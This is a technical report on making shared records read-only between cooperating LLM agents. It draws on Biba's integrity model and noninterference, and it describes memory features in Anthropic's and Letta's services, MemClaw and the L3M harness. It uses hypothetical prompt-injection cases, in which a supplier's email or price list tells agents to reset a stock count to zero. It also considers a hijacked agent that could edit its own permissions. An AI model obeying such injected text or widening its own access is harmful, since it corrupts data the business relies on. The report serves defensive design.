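# One-way information flow between cooperating AI agents: read-only shared records

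## Agents, records and permissions

In one-way information flow between cooperating AI agents, one agent may read a record that another agent keeps but may not change it. This prevents the reading agent from accidentally overwriting or deleting data that another agent depends on. It also prevents an attacker who has gained control of the reading agent from using it to tamper with that data. The restriction does not make the data accurate, so if the agent that keeps the record enters a wrong number, everyone who reads the record gets that wrong number.

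Ordinary software has had read-only files for decades. Read-only access is more complicated for language-model agents because the text they read can change what they do next, and because most of the information they rely on in a long job is in read-only records.

### What an agent keeps, and where

In this report, an agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop with tools that let it read and change things outside the conversation. The field has more or less settled on this definition. Anthropic's post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The programmer Simon Willison, who once crowdsourced 211 definitions of the word, adopts nearly the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) and adds that the loop serves a goal, so it has a stopping point. The model produces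 text that requests an action, such as opening a file or making a payment. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which produces its next request.

At each step, the model has only what training left in its weights and its context, which is the text that the harness supplies for that step. Context is measured in tokens, the word fragments in which a model handles language. It has a maximum size, but filling it is a bad idea because, as Anthropic reports, models recall information less accurately as the context grows. Anthropic attributes this partly to the usual model design, in which every token can attend to every other. This makes n² pairwise relationships for n tokens, and the model becomes less able to capture them as n grows.

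The context is also temporary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what agents carry over from one task to the next, describes it as volatile working memory that vanishes when the call to the model ends. The result, as Anthropic put it in a blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

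Anything an agent must remember between sessions has to be stored outside its context window, and the harness has to fetch it back. The store is often simple. Anthropic describes one agent that maintains a file named NOTES.md, and another that played Pokémon for thousands of steps while keeping a written tally of its training and maps of the places it had explored. After each context reset, the second agent read its own notes and continued playing. "Long-term memory" in such a system consists of a store and some tools for reading and writing it.

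A record is any stored content that outlasts one model call and that agents consult, such as a file, a database row, a memory entry or a log. The definition is deliberately broad. Ding and colleagues point out that agents also carry forward lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials and audit trails, which can all affect what an agent does next, though few of them would naturally be called memories. The owner of a record is the agent or person allowed to write it. A reader is an agent that may read it but not change it.

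Some systems store the owner of each entry with its content. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared memory, each entry has an identifier, its content, the name of the agent that owns it, a setting for who may see it, pointers to the sources and earlier entries it came from, a field for a trust label, and other metadata. *MAP-Graph* includes the extra fields because most agent memories find entries by how well their content matches a query. A score based only on content doesn't reflect who may read an entry or where it came from, so a search can return an entry that is on topic but should not support the action at hand.

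### A stock agent and a purchasing agent

Suppose a small business runs two agents. The stock agent owns the stock record, which starts at 40 units of some part, and updates it from delivery notes and supplier emails. The purchasing agent is a reader of the stock record and uses it to decide whether to buy more. It owns the order record and can spend money.

Either agent can make an honest mistake. The stock agent might misread a delivery note for 10 units as 100 and raise the count to 140, so the purchasing agent orders nothing and the business runs out. The purchasing agent might read the count correctly but order the wrong part. Text from people the business doesn't control can also mislead either agent, since the stock agent reads suppliers' emails and the purchasing agent reads their price lists and offers.

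### One pool or separate memories

The purchasing agent needs a way to find out that there are 40 units. In a 2026 essay for the blog Computer Architecture Today, Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao, computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego, treat this sort of problem as one of computer architecture and name two basic arrangements. In shared memory, all agents use one pool, such as a shared document database. In distributed memory, each agent has its own store and passes on selected parts.

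The common pool descends from the blackboard systems of the 1970s and 1980s. In those systems, several specialist programs monitored one data store, and each added a partial solution when it found something it could work on. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, which have no memory modules of their own and communicate only through the blackboard.

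A pool makes reuse easy because every agent can see what the others have found. But Yu and Zhao say that without coordination, agents overwrite each other, read outdated information or rely on inconsistent versions of the same fact. For example, if the stock count is in a pool, the purchasing agent might order 60 units and raise the count from 40 to 100 before they arrive. When the delivery comes, the stock agent adds another 60, so the count is 160 with only 100 units on the shelf. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that a shared workspace can also quickly become noisy, and describe one system, MetaGPT, in which each agent filters the pool by its own role to find what it needs.

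Separate memories avoid the collisions but need explicit synchronization, and Yu and Zhao expect the copies to diverge unless someone manages them carefully. If the purchasing agent copies a stock figure of 40 on Monday and a delivery raises the stock record to 65 on Tuesday, the agent keeps buying as if there were 40 in stock. Separate memories are also wasteful because agents recreate the same memories in several private stores. Still, some systems keep memories separate on purpose. Huang and colleagues cite TradingGPT, in which each trading agent has its own memory so that it can keep one attitude to risk, and the agents exchange selected viewpoints instead of full memories.

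*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, describes a shift from isolated agent memories, with agents exchanging messages, to common stores meant to reduce duplication. It reports that these stores became cluttered, agents contended over writes, and there was no access control based on an agent's role or permissions. These are the judgements of people who build and review such systems rather than measurements, but they agree closely.

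According to Yu and Zhao, most real systems fall between the extremes, combining local working memory with some shared items. A stock record that its owner writes and the purchasing agent only reads is one such shared item. There are no agreed rules for access in these systems, and Yu and Zhao list as an open question whether one agent's access to another's memory should be "read-only, append-only, or read-write". *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the position paper that followed in March, still calls the standard access protocol under-specified and gives only read-only and read-write as options. Although some products now offer memory that an agent can read but not write, there is no common standard.

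Research on related questions is also sparse. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that 160 dealt with whether a stored item can be revised, replaced or locked, while only 72 dealt with who or what permits the item to influence an action. They present the collection as a map of the field, not a complete census, so the ratio matters more than the exact figures.

### Four permissions

Access to a record covers at least four permissions. Read permission lets an agent obtain the record's contents. Append permission lets it add new entries without changing existing ones. Overwrite permission lets it replace the content of an existing entry, and delete permission lets it remove one. A developer can grant or refuse each permission separately for each agent and each record.

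In these terms, read-only access is the first permission alone, append-only access usually means the first two, and read-write access commonly means all four. The in-between cases are sensible. For example, a business might want its purchasing agent to read the stock record and append a query to it ("count looks low, please check") without being able to change the count of 40.

In at least one system, Memory-R1, the agent that writes to memory distinguishes between appending, overwriting and deleting. Huang and colleagues describe a memory manager that is the only agent allowed to change the memory. It must choose among named operations: ADD writes a new entry (append), UPDATE rewrites or merges an existing one (overwrite), DELETE removes one that is outdated or that new evidence clearly contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.

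Systems with "shared" memory differ in who can read and write it. In the experiments of *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agent systems with several users, every agent can read and write a single store. In *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for many agents and many users, everyone can read a public entry, but only the user who created it, or the agent that created it if no user is involved, can update or delete it. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) assigns rights to a shared workspace by role: owners have full control, stewards can edit, and viewers can load the workspace, query it and extend it with their own data but cannot modify the original. In the Talker-Reasoner design of Christakopoulou and colleagues (2024), which Huang and colleagues also cover, the shared store has one writer, the Reasoner, and one reader, the Talker, which consults it before replying.

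Knowing that two agents "share" a stock record therefore reveals almost nothing about what can happen to the 40. In a fully open pool, either agent may replace it. Some pools add a rule for settling conflicts, but the rule may have little to do with whose data it is. In the sample code for a blackboard in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the entry with the higher confidence wins. Under that rule, a purchasing agent could replace the figure that the stock agent took from a delivery note with its own guess, if it gave the guess a high enough confidence.

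Append permission needs more care than it seems to. Suppose the stock record is a running list of movements, so that the current count is

$$40 + d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k$$

with each $d$ a delivery or a correction. An agent that may only append can still add a line reading −40. Every earlier line survives untouched, and the count drops to zero. Something similar happens if readers simply take the newest line as current: appending then works like overwriting, except that the old value is still there for anyone who looks. Whether append access is harmless depends on how readers combine the entries, which the permission itself doesn't control.

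The size of the unit a permission covers also matters. Yu and Zhao ask whether that unit should be a document, a chunk of one, a key-value record or a segment of an agent's activity trace. If the stock count and the purchasing agent's queries are in one file, and the system can only grant rights over whole files, allowing the agent to edit its queries also allows it to edit the count.

### Integrity, confidentiality and prompt injection

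Refusing write permission protects the integrity of data, meaning that nobody has wrongly changed it and readers can rely on it. Confidentiality concerns who may see the data. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its entry on *information security*, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and confidentiality as preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure. *AIM* has a separate rule for each. One condition determines which entries a user can see, and another allows only the creator to update or delete an entry. It is a question of confidentiality whether the purchasing agent should see the suppliers' emails, and a question of integrity whether it can alter the stock count. Computer security has formal models for integrity questions.

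Integrity can be defined narrowly or broadly. NIST's entry on *integrity* collects more than twenty definitions, many of which require only that nobody has altered the data without authorization since its creation. A broader one, which goes back to a US Department of Defense standard, also requires that the data be "the same as that in the source documents". If the stock agent enters a delivery note for 10 units as 100 and nobody changes the entry afterwards, the record meets the narrow definition, because the stock agent was authorized to write to it, but fails the broad one, because it doesn't match the note. Denying the purchasing agent write access helps protect integrity in the narrow sense but doesn't correct the stock agent's error.

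Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line telling any automated system to set the stock count to zero. An email that falsely claims a delivery was made is different, because it misleads the agent without giving it an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a warning that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in December 2025, explains that language models are vulnerable because they have no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token from the text so far. In SQL injection, an older attack, malicious database queries exploit flaws in how an application handles user input (Mitchell, 2025, *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches*). Programmers can largely prevent it by keeping the user's input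 separate from the command. The NCSC lists several attempts to do something similar for language models, such as training a model to give real instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like one, but it thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the same way.

If the stock agent obeys the supplier's email, it changes the count from 40 to 0, and it is the agent with permission to make that change. The purchasing agent, which has money to spend, then reads the zero.

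## What one-way means: permission, data and influence

When the purchasing agent reads that false zero, information is moving in the intended direction, from owner to reader. To call the arrangement "one-way" is to make a claim about the opposite direction, and people can mean three different things by it:

1. The purchasing agent doesn't have permission to write to the stock record.
2. Data moves only from the stock agent to the purchasing agent, because the stock agent never reads anything the purchasing agent writes.
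3. Nothing the purchasing agent does can affect the stock agent or its record.

A developer can confirm that the purchasing agent lacks permission by checking one setting. Showing that the agent has no influence is much harder, and an agent without permission may still have influence.

Suppose the developer lets the stock agent read the order record so that it knows which deliveries to expect. The purchasing agent orders 20 units but enters 200 in the order record. The 20 units arrive with a delivery note that gives only the order number, so the stock agent looks up the quantity and raises the count from 40 to 240, when there are only 60 units on the shelf. The purchasing agent's mistake has made the stock record wrong, although only the stock agent wrote to it, and a log of who wrote what would show nothing unusual. The purchasing agent will later read the 240 as if it were an independent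 count.

Removing the stock agent's access to the order record stops data from moving back this way, but the purchasing agent can still influence the stock record. Suppose the purchasing agent sends the supplier an order for 200 by mistake. The supplier ships 200, and the stock agent takes the figure from the delivery note and raises the count to 240. The stock agent has read nothing the purchasing agent wrote, but the purchasing agent's order has still changed the stock record. This time the count is right, and the business wants the influence, because a stock record that orders could never affect would be useless.

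Kenneth Biba drew a similar distinction for military computers in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the MITRE Corporation, a US Air Force contractor. A direct threat to a program is an improper write to data it depends on, which can be prevented by refusing write permission. An indirect threat works through false data or faulty code that the program itself reads and uses. Biba compares the first to a knife attack and the second to poisoned food.

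### Influence links and loops

There is an influence link from agent $a$ to agent $b$ if $a$ can write something that $b$ reads. If $W(a)$ is the set of things $a$ can write and $R(b)$ is the set of things $b$ can read, the link exists when the two sets have something in common:

$$a \to b \quad \text{if} \quad W(a) \cap R(b) \neq \varnothing$$

An influence path is a chain of such links, through records or messages, by which one agent's output can affect another agent's later behaviour. Flow between an owner and a reader is one-way if there is a path from the owner to the reader and no path back. This definition covers only what agents write and read inside the system, so it excludes the supplier's van.

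A link shows only that influence is possible. The purchasing agent might read the stock count and then order printer paper for an unrelated reason. Ravi Sandhu explains in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) why security models count the link anyway. Information can flow from everything a process reads to everything it writes, and without knowing what the program does, we have to assume that it actually flows. This is a sensible assumption for a language model, since anything in its context may affect its next output.

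The assumption produces false alarms. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) complain that chaining together all potential flows leaves the analyst to check many cases that can't happen.

Now suppose the business adds an accounts agent and a customer-service agent. Each of the four agents owns one record, which only it may write, and reads the other three. No agent can change another's data, but information can flow in both directions between every pair of agents, so no part of the system is one-way. Each agent has a link to three others, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 directed links. These links form 20 loops, of which six involve two agents, eight involve three and six involve all four. With five agents there would be 20 links and 84 loops.

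One way to remove the loops is to put the agents in order and let each read only the records of agents before it. With four agents, this keeps six of the 12 links. Checking that no two agents read each other's records can miss a loop. If the purchasing agent reads the stock record, the accounts agent reads the order record and the stock agent reads the accounts agent's list of invoices, no pair has links in both directions. The mistaken 200 can still pass from the order record to the invoices and then to the stock count.

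In discussing Dorothy Denning's 1970s work on information flow, Sandhu explains that there is no point in giving two classes different labels if information may flow from each to the other. Four agents that all read each other's records are therefore a single class, and any one of them can pass an error to all the others.

### Biba's rules

Biba's model has rules that rule out paths back as well as direct writes. It divides a system into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. In the running example, the agents are subjects and the records are objects. Each has an integrity level. An object's level depends on how much damage someone could do by tampering with it, and a subject's level depends on how far its user can be trusted not to tamper. Writing $i(s)$ for the level of a subject and $i(o)$ for the level of an object, the strict version of the model has two main rules:

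- A subject may write an object only if $i(s) \geq i(o)$.
- A subject may read an object only if $i(o) \geq i(s)$.

A further rule lets a subject call only on subjects at or below its own level. Biba treats such a call as a kind of modification because it changes the receiving subject's state. If the purchasing agent can ask the stock agent for a recount, it can affect the stock agent without write access to any record.

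The two main rules together put a limit on every influence path. Suppose a subject $s$ reads object $o_1$ and then writes object $o_2$. The read rule requires $i(o_1) \geq i(s)$ and the write rule requires $i(s) \geq i(o_2)$, so

$$i(o_2) \leq i(s) \leq i(o_1)$$

The same holds at the next step, when another subject reads $o_2$ and writes $o_3$, so the level can't rise along any path. If the stock record has a higher level than the order record, nothing in the order record can reach the stock record, however many agents are in between. The read rule would stop the mistaken 200, because the stock agent could not open the order record.

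Ordinary permissions give no such guarantee. Biba also considers access control lists, which name the users who may read or modify each object. These lists control direct modification, but he finds that they don't support any precise statement about indirect modification, partly because privileged users can change who is on them.

Biba's guarantee depends on people assigning the levels correctly, and it doesn't cover mistakes that begin inside a subject. Biba calls these internal threats and leaves them to program verification, or proving that a program does what it should. According to a Purdue University lecture on Biba's model, integrity differs from secrecy in a related way, because a subject can introduce bad data without having read any but has to read a secret before it can leak it. The stock agent, for example, breaks none of Biba's rules when it misreads 10 units as 100.

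Biba also describes a looser version, the ring policy, which keeps the write rule and drops the read rule. Subjects may read anything but may write only at their own level or below. This version is closest to a plain read-only record. It is much more flexible, but Biba says each subject then has to check for itself whether what it reads is valid.

### What the rules would cost the purchasing agent

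The strict rules work badly for the purchasing agent. Suppose supplier emails have integrity level 1, because anyone can send one, and the order record has level 2, because adding an entry to it spends money. The stock agent reads supplier emails, so its own level is at most 1. It can therefore write only to objects at level 1, so the stock record must also be at level 1.

The purchasing agent has to be at level 2 to write to the order record, but at that level it can't read the stock record to find out how many parts there are. If the developer lowers it to level 1, it can read that there are 40 units but can't order more. Biba acknowledges that the strict policy has the drawback of "making many objects inaccessible".

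Biba's low-water-mark policy allows the read but lowers the reader. After a subject reads an object, its new level is the lower of the two:

$$i_{\text{new}}(s) = \min\big(i(s),\, i(o)\big)$$

The purchasing agent starts at level 2, where it can place any order. When it reads the stock record to find out how much to buy, it learns that there are 40 units but falls to level 1 and loses its permission to buy. The system then refuses its order for 60 more.

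Biba says this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, and that a subject that has lost access it needs can't recover without starting from scratch. For a language-model agent, that would mean a new session with an empty context. The purchasing agent would be back at level 2, but it would no longer have the count. It couldn't leave itself a note either, because any note it wrote after dropping to level 1 would also be at level 1, and reading that note would lower the agent to level 1 again.

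The Secure Systems Lab at Stony Brook University calls this problem self-revocation. The lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* remedies it by refusing the read instead of the later write. The system tracks which processes would lose access they need if their trust level dropped, and stops them from opening the less trusted file. The purchasing agent would get an error when it tried to read the stock count, before it started an order. That is easier to handle than a failure halfway through a purchase, but the agent still can't do its job.

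The low-water mark has worked tolerably on ordinary computers. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a Linux add-on with two levels. System programs and configuration files are high, and user files, downloads and the network are low. LOMAC lowers any high-level process that reads from the low level and never raises it again. It has no way to distinguish a process that is still running properly from one that an attacker controls, so it treats both the same way. The chief scientist at Fraser's laboratory once used a machine for 11 days without noticing that Fraser had reinstalled LOMAC on it, although he used it only lightly.

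LOMAC goes unnoticed because most programs that read from the network have no need to change system files. Fraser had to make exceptions for the few that do, including a program that sets up the network connection on instructions from a remote server, the program that collects log messages, and the one that lets administrators log in remotely. LOMAC never lowers the level of these trusted programs, and if an attacker took over one that was running at the high level, LOMAC would not stop it from doing harm. The purchasing agent resembles these exceptions because its job is to read something untrusted and then do something important. If the developer exempts it, the ring policy applies to it again.

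Another of Fraser's exceptions, a copying program, suggests a better arrangement. An administrator can use it to move a file from the low part to the high part, presumably after checking the file by hand. In the business, a person could compare the stock record with the shelf and copy the figure into a second record at level 2. The purchasing agent could then read that record and place an order without breaking a rule or losing its level. This takes the person's time, and any mistake in the check could put a wrong count in the second record.

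A less restrictive option is to allow every action and record what could have influenced the result. Biba describes an audit version of the low-water mark that blocks nothing but marks each object with the level of the lowest-level information that could have affected it. If the purchasing agent reads the stock record and places an order, the order record gets a mark of 1, so anyone who checks it can see that a supplier's email could have influenced it. Some later designs for language-model agents also track data this way, by attaching labels to it.

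### Secrecy rules run in the opposite direction

The best-known rules for secrecy came out of work that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula did in the 1970s for the US military. They are the mirror image of Biba's. If $c(s)$ is a subject's security clearance and $c(o)$ is an object's classification, then:

- A subject may read an object only if $c(s) \geq c(o)$.
- A subject may write an object only if $c(o) \geq c(s)$.

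Under these rules, information can move only towards greater secrecy, so a general can read a public notice but can't copy a secret into it. Biba's rules allow information to move only towards lower integrity. A more trusted agent can publish a figure for less trusted agents to read, but those agents can't send anything back.

Secrecy rules don't protect a record from tampering. Bell and LaPadula's write rule lets a subject with the lowest clearance write to the most secret object in the system, even though it can't read that object. If the business classified its stock count as secret and relied on these rules, any agent with a low clearance could overwrite the 40.

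Using one label for both secrecy and integrity doesn't work either. Ray (2018) explains in a lecture at Colorado State University that no information can then flow between levels. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, an agent can't read anything with a higher label, and under Biba's it can't read anything with a lower one, so it can read only material at its own level. Each record therefore needs separate labels for secrecy and integrity. A supplier's confidential offer, for example, might be high in secrecy and low in integrity.

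### Which party read-only access protects

Read-only access stops readers from changing a record, but it doesn't protect them from bad data in it. It is therefore most useful when the record's owner is more trustworthy than its readers. Bad data is then more likely to come from the readers, who can't write to the record but can still get good data from it.

Biba's own example is a database of transport routes between US states. Many unimportant programs use it, but in a national emergency the military would rely on it to move supplies. The unimportant programs need to read the database but have no reason to change it, so making it read-only for them hardly limits them and prevents a great deal of harm. The business would be in a similar position if its stock agent took its count only from warehouse scanners, while its purchasing agent read offers from strangers on the internet. An attacker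 who took over the purchasing agent could place bad orders but could not rewrite the count.

In the running example, however, the stock agent reads emails from suppliers, and the purchasing agent can spend money. If the purchasing agent is more reliable, making the stock record read-only prevents it from correcting the stock agent's errors, while every false figure in the record still reaches the agent that can spend money. The restriction prevents accidental overwrites and makes it clear which agent entered a wrong count, but it doesn't protect against the supplier's false email, which is the most serious danger in this case.

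It may be hard to say which agent is more trustworthy, because the purchasing agent also reads suppliers' price lists. Under Biba's approach, a subject that has read text from a stranger deserves no more trust than the stranger. By that standard, both agents are at level 1, and only a person is left at level 2 to place the orders. Most businesses would find this too strict, since many emails are honest and a model often handles them correctly. Experiments are needed to measure how often a false entry misleads the agent that reads it.

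### Removing the reader's actions

Levels and links are ways to prevent influence, and it helps to define influence separately. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined its absence, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

The definition works by deletion. Take any sequence $w$ of actions by everyone in the system. Let $w \setminus r$ be the same sequence without the reader's actions, and let $\text{view}_o$ be everything the owner sees afterwards. The reader does not interfere with the owner if

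$$\text{view}_o(w) = \text{view}_o(w \setminus r) \quad \text{for every sequence } w$$

In the earlier example of the mistaken order for 20 units, the purchasing agent enters 200 in the order record, a van delivers 20 units with a note that gives only the order number, and the stock agent updates its count to 240. If the purchasing agent had made no entry and everything else were the same, the stock agent would find no matching order when the van arrived, and the count would stay at 40 until someone investigated. The two results differ, so the purchasing agent interferes with the stock agent. If the stock agent had no access to the order record, it would do the same thing in both cases.

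A single difference is enough to fail the test, but matching results can't prove that a system passes, because the condition has to hold for every possible sequence. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) shows how to prove noninterference from the system's permissions, without trying every sequence. The key condition is that whenever one party can alter something another can observe, the policy must list the first party as allowed to interfere with the second. This is the same as the influence link above, so looking for paths back is a reasonable way to check for one-way flow. The paper also derives Bell and LaPadula's rules as a special case.

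The proof assumes that the access controls work correctly. In particular, an action's result can depend only on what the party taking it is allowed to observe, and the action can change only what that party is allowed to alter. The model of the system is also deterministic, so the same actions always give the same result. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nobody has deleted anything. A tester would have to fix the random choices or compare many runs with the reader's actions to many runs without them.

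Noninterference can also be stricter than the business wants. Suppose the purchasing agent notices that the count looks wrong and reports it to a stock clerk, who checks the shelf and passes a correction to the stock agent. This arrangement is sensible, but it fails the test because the purchasing agent has influenced the stock record. Rushby discusses a similar problem in an encryption device, where messages must cross from one side to the other, but only through the component that encrypts them or the one that handles their address headers. The solution, which he credits to Haigh and Young, is to delete only those actions that the approved intermediary did not follow up. The purchasing agent's report would then stay in the sequence if the clerk acted on it, and the test would catch only influence that bypassed the clerk, not mistakes the clerk made.

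The test also depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users can presumably get information outside the system, but they don't try to describe how. When the tester deletes the purchasing agent's order, the supplier's delivery stays in the sequence, because the test removes only the purchasing agent's actions. In reality, there would have been no delivery without the order. The stock agent can therefore pass the test even though orders affect stock through the supplier. This is fine in an honest business, where deliveries are supposed to change the count, but it is a problem if an attacker controls the purchasing agent and can get a supplier to email the stock agent on its behalf.

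A reader that writes nothing can still influence the record's owner through timing. If the purchasing agent checks the stock record thousands of times an hour, the database may slow down, or the two agents may use up a limit they share on calls to the language model. The stock agent then records a delivery an hour late, and the count is wrong for that hour. Deleting the purchasing agent's reads would have made the update arrive on time. Whether this counts as interference depends on whether the tester includes timing in what the owner sees. Comparing only the final counts would miss the delay.

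The purchasing agent can also influence the stock agent just by looking things up, if the database logs every read and the stock agent uses the log to decide which parts to count first. If the stock agent sends out each new count and waits for an acknowledgement, the purchasing agent can delay it by not replying. Biba generally requires that a subject not learn whether its call to another subject succeeded, which removes that acknowledgement.

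A developer can reduce these effects by giving the purchasing agent a copy of the stock record that the system refreshes on a fixed schedule, say once an hour. If the copy is on a separate machine and the agents don't share any limits, the purchasing agent can read it any number of times without slowing the stock agent down. The count it reads may be up to an hour old.

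## How a system makes a record read-only for some agents

A rule that the purchasing agent may not change the stock record is only useful if the agent's attempts to change the record fail. The language model only requests the change, so the programs that receive the request have to reject it.

### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a supplier's price list contains a line telling automated buyers to reset the stock count. The purchasing agent obeys it and requests a write that would change the count from 40 to 0. A system that stops this goes through five steps:

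1. It establishes which agent is calling. The identity has to come from something the agent can't choose, such as the session or the secret key behind the request. A name that the model typed into the request proves nothing.
2. It looks up what that agent may do to this particular record. The purchasing agent may read the stock record and do nothing else to it.
3. It refuses the write before any data changes and sends the model an error message.
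4. It applies the same check on every other route to the data, such as a shell command, a bulk import or a tool for restoring old versions.
5. It logs the attempt. A refused write does no harm to the count, but it may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the purchasing agent.

An alternative is to write "never edit the stock record" in the purchasing agent's prompt. This will often work, but a prompt injection in the price list may override the instruction. The model may also fail to follow it in a long context, or make an exception.

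Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness built at Amazon on the assumption that hostile text has already taken control of the model. They ask what the surrounding code would still prevent. In one example, an agent reads in a file that it may push its changes to a project's main branch. The model may then try to do so, but the push fails because nothing the model reads can change its permissions.

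Telling the model about a restriction is still useful because it helps it avoid failed attempts. *Using agent memory* explains that Anthropic's service automatically adds a note to the agent's standing instructions, listing each memory the agent can reach and whether it may write there. L3M doesn't offer the model tools that it has no permission to use. Prompts can also include guidance that permissions can't express. In Anthropic's service, a developer can attach up to 4,096 characters of guidance to a memory, such as advice to check it before starting any task.

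### Where the refusal happens

Anthropic's guide covers Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents on Anthropic's models. A memory store in this service is a collection of text documents. When a developer attaches a store to a session, it appears as a directory in the session's sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. The agent uses the same file tools on it as on any other directory. Each attachment has an access setting, and if the setting is read_only, the filesystem rejects any write. This applies to both editing tools and shell commands because both go through the filesystem.

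Access is set separately for each session a store is attached to, so one session can write to a store that another can only read. The business could attach the stock store to the stock agent's session with read_write access and to the purchasing agent's session with read_only access. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the feature, suggests a similar arrangement, with a store for the whole organization that agents can only read and a writable store for each user.

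However, the default is read_write. A developer who forgets the setting gives the purchasing agent full control of the stock record, and nothing will look wrong until the agent changes the record. The setting also applies to a whole store, so the business has to keep the count and the purchasing agent's queries about it in separate stores. This is easy enough because a session can have up to eight stores.

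Each time a session changes a memory, the service saves a version and records which session made the change. If the count drops to 0, the developer can find out which session did it and write the old figure back. The service keeps versions for 30 days, even if the memory is deleted, and keeps the recent versions of a live memory for longer. A developer can erase the content of an old version, such as one that contains a password, but the information about who made the change and when remains.

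A refused write changes nothing, so it produces no version. Someone who monitors only the version history would therefore miss failed attempts to change the count. These attempts should appear in the session's event stream, which contains the agent's tool calls and their results.

Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, originally blocked edits in the agents' memory tools. It stores shared text in memory blocks, and Letta's *Shared memory* explains that a developer can mark a block as read-only, after which these tools refuse to edit it. But the mark applies to every agent, so a block can't be writable for the stock agent and read-only for the purchasing agent. This means an agent can't own a block as its only writer.

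The business could work around this by leaving the block writable and following Letta's advice to designate one agent as the "owner" for major edits, while the others only append. But nothing would stop the purchasing agent from breaking this convention. Alternatively, the business could make the block read-only for both agents and have an ordinary program update the count through Letta's programming interface (API), which can still change the block. If the count comes from warehouse scanners, the program may be the better owner anyway, because the text of an email can't make it write a zero. If the count comes from delivery notes and emails, a model probably has to read them first.

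Letta's newer system uses Git, version-control software that gives each user a full local copy of a shared set of files, called a repository. According to Letta's newer guide, also titled *Shared memory*, the organization owns each shared repository and every agent that needs it gets its own copy. An agent edits its copy, records the changes as commits and pushes them to a shared server, and other agents then pull them into their copies. An agent can change its own copy freely, so a read-only rule has to take effect when the agent tries to push.

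Letta now has read-only access for individual agents, but it may be hard for developers to set up. In July 2026, Letta's *Cloud repositories* said that newly attached repositories got read_write access by default. It also said that the software kit couldn't create read-only attachments, though any existing ones kept their permissions. *Manage shared memory*, from August, describes a way to attach a repository permanently. Its example specifies the agent and the repository but no permission, although Letta's reference for the software kit lists an optional argument for further settings. A developer who copies the example will probably get a writable attachment.

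### Who is calling

A per-agent permission works only if one agent can't pass itself off as another. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes how MemClaw, a commercial memory service, handles this. Every request to MemClaw includes a secret key that belongs either to a single agent or to a tenant (a customer's whole account). If the key belongs to an agent, MemClaw looks up that agent in its own records and adds the agent's identity to the request, removing any sender identity already there. The purchasing agent therefore can't pose as the stock agent by putting a different name in its request.

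A tenant key isn't tied to a particular agent. If the business gives both its agents the same tenant key, MemClaw can't distinguish them, so it can't enforce rules about what each may do.

L3M applies the same principle to messages between agents. The tool for sending a message has no field for the sender, because the host computer fills that in, along with the time. Each message takes one line in the recipient's inbox and can't contain a line break, so an agent can't hide a second message with a false sender inside the first.

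Once a system knows who is calling, it can reliably record who wrote each entry. This is part of the entry's provenance, which also includes when it was written and from what sources. To test MemClaw's provenance, Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries, with each chain describing an invented technical incident. The entries were, in order, an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check that the fix had worked, and each entry after the first pointed to the one before it. A test program, ArgusFleet, then traced each chain back from its last entry. It reached the first entry in all 50 chains and found the correct writer at every step.

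MemClaw accepts at most ten writes per second from a tenant. In earlier runs that exceeded this limit, a rejected write broke the rest of its chain. Margalit and colleagues got complete chains by slowing to eight writes per second.

The result shows that MemClaw stores a writer's identity and returns it intact. The test didn't include an agent trying to write under a false name. The links between entries are whatever the writer declared, so if the stock agent cites the wrong delivery note, the chain will lead to the wrong note.

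### Who may change the permission

Permissions are also stored data, so someone has to control who can edit them. If the purchasing agent could edit the permission list, it could give itself write access to the stock record and then change the count without breaking any rule.

L3M handles this by specifying who writes each part of an agent. It stores everything in Git, and an agent consists of a name and a set of Git references, which are named pointers to a history of files. These are the main ones:

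| Reference | What it holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| workspace | the agent's work | the agent |
| persona branch | the agent's copy of its prompt files, its preferences and the programs it has written | the agent |
| grants | the agent's permissions and budget | the agent's parent or a human |
| claims | the places where the agent may write files | the harness |
| state | a log of everything that happened in the agent's sessions | the harness |
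| inbox | messages to the agent | the senders |
| ledger (one for all agents) | which agents exist, who started them and what permissions they received | the harness |

No agent can set its own permissions. An agent's parent, which is the agent that started it, can pass on only permissions that fall within its own. If a child asks for more, the harness refuses the whole request instead of granting the part that is allowed.

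The log is append-only and only the harness can write to it, so a hijacked purchasing agent can't delete the evidence of what it did. The harness stores the log entry for an action before it starts the action. If the program crashes halfway through an order, the log will at least show that the order was about to start.

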